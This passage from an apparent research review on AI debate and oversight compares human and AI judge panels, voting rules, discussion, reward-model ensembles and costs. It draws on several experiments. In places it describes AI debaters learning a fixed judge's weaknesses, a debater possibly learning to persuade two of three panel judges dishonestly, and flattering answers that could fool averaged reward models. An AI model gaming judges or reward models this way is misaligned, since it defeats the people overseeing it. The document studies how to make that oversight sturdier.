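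In the main experiment, participants then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. Next, they read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. Each person saw only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

Of the 92 people who judged alone, 41.3% were right before the debate and 57.6% after it. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among 80 people who questioned a single AI consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

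Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time (confidence interval 49% to 67%), so it is unclear whether the debate helped them.

The researchers also had groups of two to four people discuss a debate for 3 to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator. In a separate experiment, one person discussed it with two AI models. For the voting results, the researchers took people from these experiments and the main one who had read the same debate and sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three, without convening the groups. They then counted the answers each person had given before any discussion.

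| Method | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The discussion figures show the accuracy of individuals, while the voting figures show the accuracy of groups. The improvements after debate were statistically significant for single judges and both kinds of vote, but not for either discussion experiment.

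Voting had the highest accuracy, but Carro and colleagues don't report a direct test of voting against single judges. Their other figures allow a rough comparison. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, about 190 of the 324 participants (58.6%) were right after the debate. The majority was right in 45 of the 72 groups (62.5%), so voting's advantage was about 4 points, but with so few groups the margin of error is about 11 points. Weighting by confidence made the right answer win in only two more groups.

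If each judge is right 58.6% of the time, a majority of three will be right 62.8% of the time when their errors are independent, and 58.6% when they always make the same mistakes. We would therefore expect independent judges to gain about 4 points, as these groups did, but 72 groups are far too few to tell the two figures apart, so the experiment shows little about how many errors people share.

Voting can also exaggerate the improvement from debate. Before the debate, about 48% of the 324 people were right, and a majority vote makes a group slightly less accurate when its members are right less than half the time. After the debate, more than half were right, so a vote helped. If errors were independent, a 10-point improvement for individuals would become a 15-point improvement for panels, even though people would have learned the same amount from the debate in both cases.

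### What the panel members believed beforehand

Members' prior beliefs made a much larger difference than the voting rule. After the debate, the majority was right in 83% of panels where most members had started with the true general belief, but in only 42% of panels where most had started with the false one. The corresponding figures for individuals were about 70% and 44%, so voting helped only the panels that were mostly well informed.

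There were only 36 groups of each kind, but the gap is large and fits the prediction that voting preserves a shared bias. An overseer who recruits judges from one profession or political group may therefore get a panel whose members agree on a wrong answer.

Choosing members with different beliefs doesn't by itself solve the problem, because when an odd number of people are split between two beliefs, one side always has a majority. One alternative is to look at who changed their mind. An argument that persuades people who started on opposite sides has at least convinced judges with different reasons to doubt it, though it could still exploit a weakness they share, as the ice-cube argument does.

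### Why discussion added so little

Of the 127 people who discussed a debate with other people, six switched from a wrong answer to the right one and seven switched from right to wrong. Of the 105 who discussed it with AI models, nine switched to the right answer and six to the wrong one. Both results are consistent with discussion having no effect.

The members may have had little to tell one another, since they had all read the same debate and none was recruited for expertise in the subject. A discussion that included someone with relevant knowledge might have gone differently. In an earlier experiment that Carro and colleagues cite, one minute of discussion was enough to improve a group's collective answers, so the short length of these discussions is a less likely explanation.

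In the groups of people, discussion raised average confidence from 66 to 71 but did not change accuracy. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy after a debate and before discussion. People who rated their confidence at 75 or higher were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in that analysis. A panel that weights votes by confidence should therefore record it before its members talk. Weighting is also risky after consultancy, which made people much more confident without making them more accurate.

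### How pooled votes reached 98%

The result was much stronger in Khan and colleagues' experiment with science fiction stories, where pooling people's verdicts on finished debates gave an accuracy of as much as 98%, compared with about 88% for individual judges.

The difference in starting accuracy explains much of the contrast with Carro's panels. The next table shows how often a majority would be right if judges made errors independently.

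| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of three | Majority of seven | Errors removed by a panel of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 63% | 69% | 11% |
| 75% | 84% | 93% | 38% |
| 88% | 96% | 99% | 67% |

A panel of three can make far fewer errors than a single judge when the judges are usually right, because two of them will rarely be wrong on the same case unless something causes them to err together. If the judges are right only slightly more often than chance, two of them will often be wrong on the same case, and the panel will help very little.

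Starting accuracy is only part of the explanation, because pooling would not have helped if every judge had been wrong on the same 12% of questions. The improvement suggests that few of the false arguments misled most of the judges.

Khan and colleagues traced two-thirds of the mistakes to an honest debater who had used the evidence badly. That fault affects everyone who reads the transcript, but it can make mistakes more common without making most judges wrong. Suppose judges are always right on two-thirds of the questions and right 64% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 88%, yet a large panel would get nearly every question right, because most judges choose the correct answer even on the difficult ones.

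The unfamiliar stories and verified quotations made this setting favourable to voting. The 98% is also the highest figure from several ways of combining votes. It may come from only the 47 questions that the judges shared, in which case the pooled verdict was wrong once. Nobody had trained the debaters on these judges' verdicts, so the result doesn't show how many errors the judges would share after a system had searched for arguments that fool them.

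### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges. Most of the models already knew the facts, so the researchers instructed some to hold a true general belief and others a false one. Every panel had three or seven members, and the majority was one judge larger than the minority. The majority held the true belief in half of the panels and the false one in the other half.

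In the uniform panels, every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels used five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave each member a different invented identity, including a religion, gender and political affiliation.

| Panel and method | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 3 judges, vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| Uniform, 7 judges, vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | |
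| Uniform, 3 judges, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| Uniform, 7 judges, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | |
| Uniform, 3 judges, discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Uniform, 7 judges, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Uniform, 3 judges, forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Mixed, 3 judges, discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Mixed, 7 judges, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

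None of the votes became significantly more accurate after the debate, and larger panels were not reliably more accurate than smaller ones. But the design limited how much voting could help. After the debate, three-judge panels with a true-belief majority were right 95% of the time and those with a false-belief majority 12%, so the average was bound to be near 50%. Adding four judges couldn't change this much, because half of the larger panels still had a one-vote majority for the false belief. The experiment confirms that voting preserves a majority's error, but it provides little evidence about how large panels would perform if their members were chosen at random.

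The same debates often moved AI judges with different beliefs in opposite directions. In every experiment with panels, debate made judges with the true belief more accurate and those with the false belief less accurate. For example, in the uniform three-judge panels that discussed the case freely, accuracy rose from 91% to 97% among judges with the true belief and fell from 11% to 4% among those with the false belief. These judges, like Carla in the earlier example, moved away from an argument that others accept. Human judges working alone became more accurate whether they held the true belief (from 62% to 70%) or the false one (from 20% to 44%). The AI judges may have been obeying an instruction to keep their assigned belief, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge, so their behaviour is weak evidence about people who sincerely hold a false belief.

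Forcing a panel to agree reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Of the judges in the minority, 54% changed their answer when the panel had to reach a consensus, compared with 25% when it didn't. The researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which could account for as many as 4.1 of the 4.9 points lost.

Discussion significantly improved accuracy only in the mixed panels of seven, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The debate had reduced their accuracy before the discussion, so they ended just 3 points above where they started. The uniform panels of seven lost nearly 3 points during discussion, and the difference between the two kinds of panel is unlikely to be due to chance.

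One reason may be that more members of the mixed panels knew the right answer. Before the debate, the mixed panels were already 11 points more accurate than the uniform panels, because some models resisted the false belief they had been given. If members tend to follow the majority, and the majority is right more often, discussion will raise accuracy. But this may not be the whole explanation, because in the mixed panels of seven, 28% of judges in the minority with a false belief adopted the right answer, while only 11% of those in the minority with a true belief abandoned it. In the uniform panels, judges abandoned right answers more often than they adopted them.

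The mixed panels differed from the uniform ones in both model and invented identity, so the results don't show which difference helped. The researchers also didn't test voting with mixed panels. That is the test an overseer would most want, because a vote takes less effort than a discussion.

In all these experiments, with human and AI judges, the debaters had no information about the panel and didn't learn from its verdicts. In contrast, the models that Kenton and colleagues trained against a fixed judge gradually learned its weaknesses. A debater trained against a panel that votes needs to persuade only a majority, so it might learn to exploit two of three judges and ignore the third, who would keep dissenting. Rewarding the debater for each vote, instead of only for winning, would give it a reason to persuade the third judge too, honestly or not.

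### When AI judges make the same mistakes

An experiment with many more verdicts shows how little voting can gain when judges are wrong about the same cases. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges. Each judge received a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and labelled the solution right or wrong. The questions covered mathematics, science and common sense, and each judge gave 64,824 verdicts under each set of conditions.

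The best judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Among the ten possible panels of three drawn from the five best judges, the best was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than Phi-4 alone, and the worst was right 88.82% of the time. If the three members of the best panel had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 96.8% of the time, so shared errors removed nearly all of the possible gain.

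The panels could have been more varied. All five judges came from two model families, Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, so every panel of three included at least two judges from the same family. Laddha and colleagues suggest that panels of judges chosen because they make different errors might do better, but an overseer would first need to know which cases each judge gets wrong. They also cite earlier work in which a diverse panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge.

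Some of the judges' shared errors may be mistakes in how their verdicts were marked. On one test of common sense, all five judges scored between 79.4% and 79.7%, even though they had the correct answer in front of them. Such similar scores on such an easy task suggest that the program that marks the verdicts may be wrong about some cases, and Laddha and colleagues accept that it misclassifies a small fraction. If marking mistakes do account for some of the shared errors, the judges share fewer real errors than the panels' results suggest, and no panel could have gained all of the missing 7 points.

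The researchers also had groups of three judges criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. None of these groups did better than its best member working alone. The most accurate group that combined different models was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for its best member. Laddha and colleagues think a simple verdict of right or wrong gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread easily.

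Judges from different developers can have the same weakness. Carro and colleagues tested small models from Alibaba, Meta and Google and found that all three strongly favoured whichever argument came first. When the right argument came second, accuracy after the debate among judges instructed to hold the true belief fell from 86% to 58% for Alibaba's Qwen, from 87% to 53% for Meta's Llama, and from 72% to 20% for Google's Gemma. On a panel, these three would often have been wrong together. Showing just one of them each debate in both orders would expose the problem. Including Claude Sonnet 4, which had no such preference, would also have helped.

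How much AI judges' errors overlap therefore depends on the models and the task. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, described in the theory section, reports a similarly wide range in its calculations, where an unlimited number of agents could remove most of a single agent's errors or hardly any.

### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can apply the same idea to reward models. They train several on people's ratings and combine the scores, usually by taking the average or the lowest. This is called an ensemble.

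Suppose three reward models each give an ordinary answer a score of 5, and give a strange but flattering answer scores of 8, 7 and 2. The flattering answer has the higher average, 5.7, so training on the average would encourage it. Training on the lowest score would discourage it, because one model gave it a 2. Like requiring a panel to be unanimous, though, this method would also discourage a good answer that a single model wrongly scores low.

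An ensemble can correct mistakes that arise when a particular reward model learns the ratings badly, but not mistakes in the ratings themselves. If raters prefer long answers whatever their quality, and all three models learn accurately from those ratings, all three will give long answers high scores.

Training each reward model on a different group of raters would make the ensemble more like a human panel, because a low score from one model could then reflect an objection from its raters. Three models trained on the same pooled ratings would not preserve that group's objection, even if they disagreed for other reasons.

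### Which differences between judges matter

Three differences seem especially likely to matter: what judges know, what they believe beforehand, and how they check an argument.

The most obvious difference between judges is knowledge. One person who understands why floating ice doesn't raise the water level can expose an argument that fools everyone else. But if a panel of seven votes, that person would lose six to one. Weighting votes by confidence might not help, because six people who are 60% confident outweigh one who is certain. Sending every case with even one dissenter to an expert would catch the mistake, but it would create a lot of work. If seven judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, at least one of them gets the answer wrong in more than half of all cases.

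Experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest that prior beliefs matter a great deal for both human and AI judges. The human judges had no expertise in the topics, so the experiments don't test whether adding an expert helps.

Judges who use different methods of checking could help catch bad arguments even when they know and believe the same things. One judge might read a computer program's code, another might run the program, and a third might try to break it. A misleading comment might fool the first judge but wouldn't change how the program runs.

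Laddha and colleagues provide some evidence that how a model judges affects its accuracy. They had the same models judge solutions both immediately and after writing out their reasoning. Reasoning raised one Qwen model's accuracy from 71% to 95% on a test that requires working out what a pronoun refers to, but lowered it from 98% to 92% on a set of mathematics problems. The best panel of three combined two judges that answered immediately with one that reasoned first, but it gained only 0.06 points. All three compared the solution with the same correct answer, so their methods differed less than reading a program differs from running it.

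Superficial differences between judges may do little to help a panel catch bad arguments. Laddha and colleagues gave judges six personas, such as a strict one and a lenient one. When the larger Qwen 3 model gave immediate verdicts, its accuracy varied by only 0.08 points across the personas. This gives no sign that personas turn one model into several useful judges, although judges with similar accuracy could still make different mistakes. The lenient persona did change a weaker model's verdicts, and that model's accuracy fell by 10 points.

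The right combination of judges may also vary from case to case. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Who Judges the Judge?* that single AI judges are biased and that fixed panels can't adapt. They propose a system that learns to assemble a suitable panel on demand. Such a system needs cases with known answers to learn which judges are reliable, so it would be hardest to build for tasks that people can't check.

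### What a panel costs

A panel of three human judges needs about three times as much total time as one judge. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human verdicts in a little over 1,000 hours, or roughly nine minutes each, so three judges would need nearly half an hour of judging time per case. Carro and colleagues paid about £17 an hour to people who judged a single debate. At that rate, a case that takes each judge nine minutes would cost about £2.60 with one judge and £7.90 with three. Discussion among the judges adds to the cost, because they have to be available at the same time.

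An overseer who uses the majority vote of three judges needs to ask the third only when the first two disagree, because otherwise the third can't change the result. If each judge is right 75% of the time and the judges err independently, this reduces the average number of verdicts per case from three to about 2.4.

AI judges are cheaper, but a panel of them still has to improve results to justify its cost. In Laddha's experiment, a panel of three used three times as many judgements as Phi-4 alone and did almost no better. The money might be better spent elsewhere, for example on stronger debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they aren't, their debate gives a panel little useful information.

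Training may not need a full panel for every case. As explained in the theory section, judges' individual quirks also average out over training if a different, randomly chosen person judges each case, and this takes no more judgments than using the same judge throughout. Individual verdicts are still vulnerable, because a judge who is easily misled will decide some cases alone.
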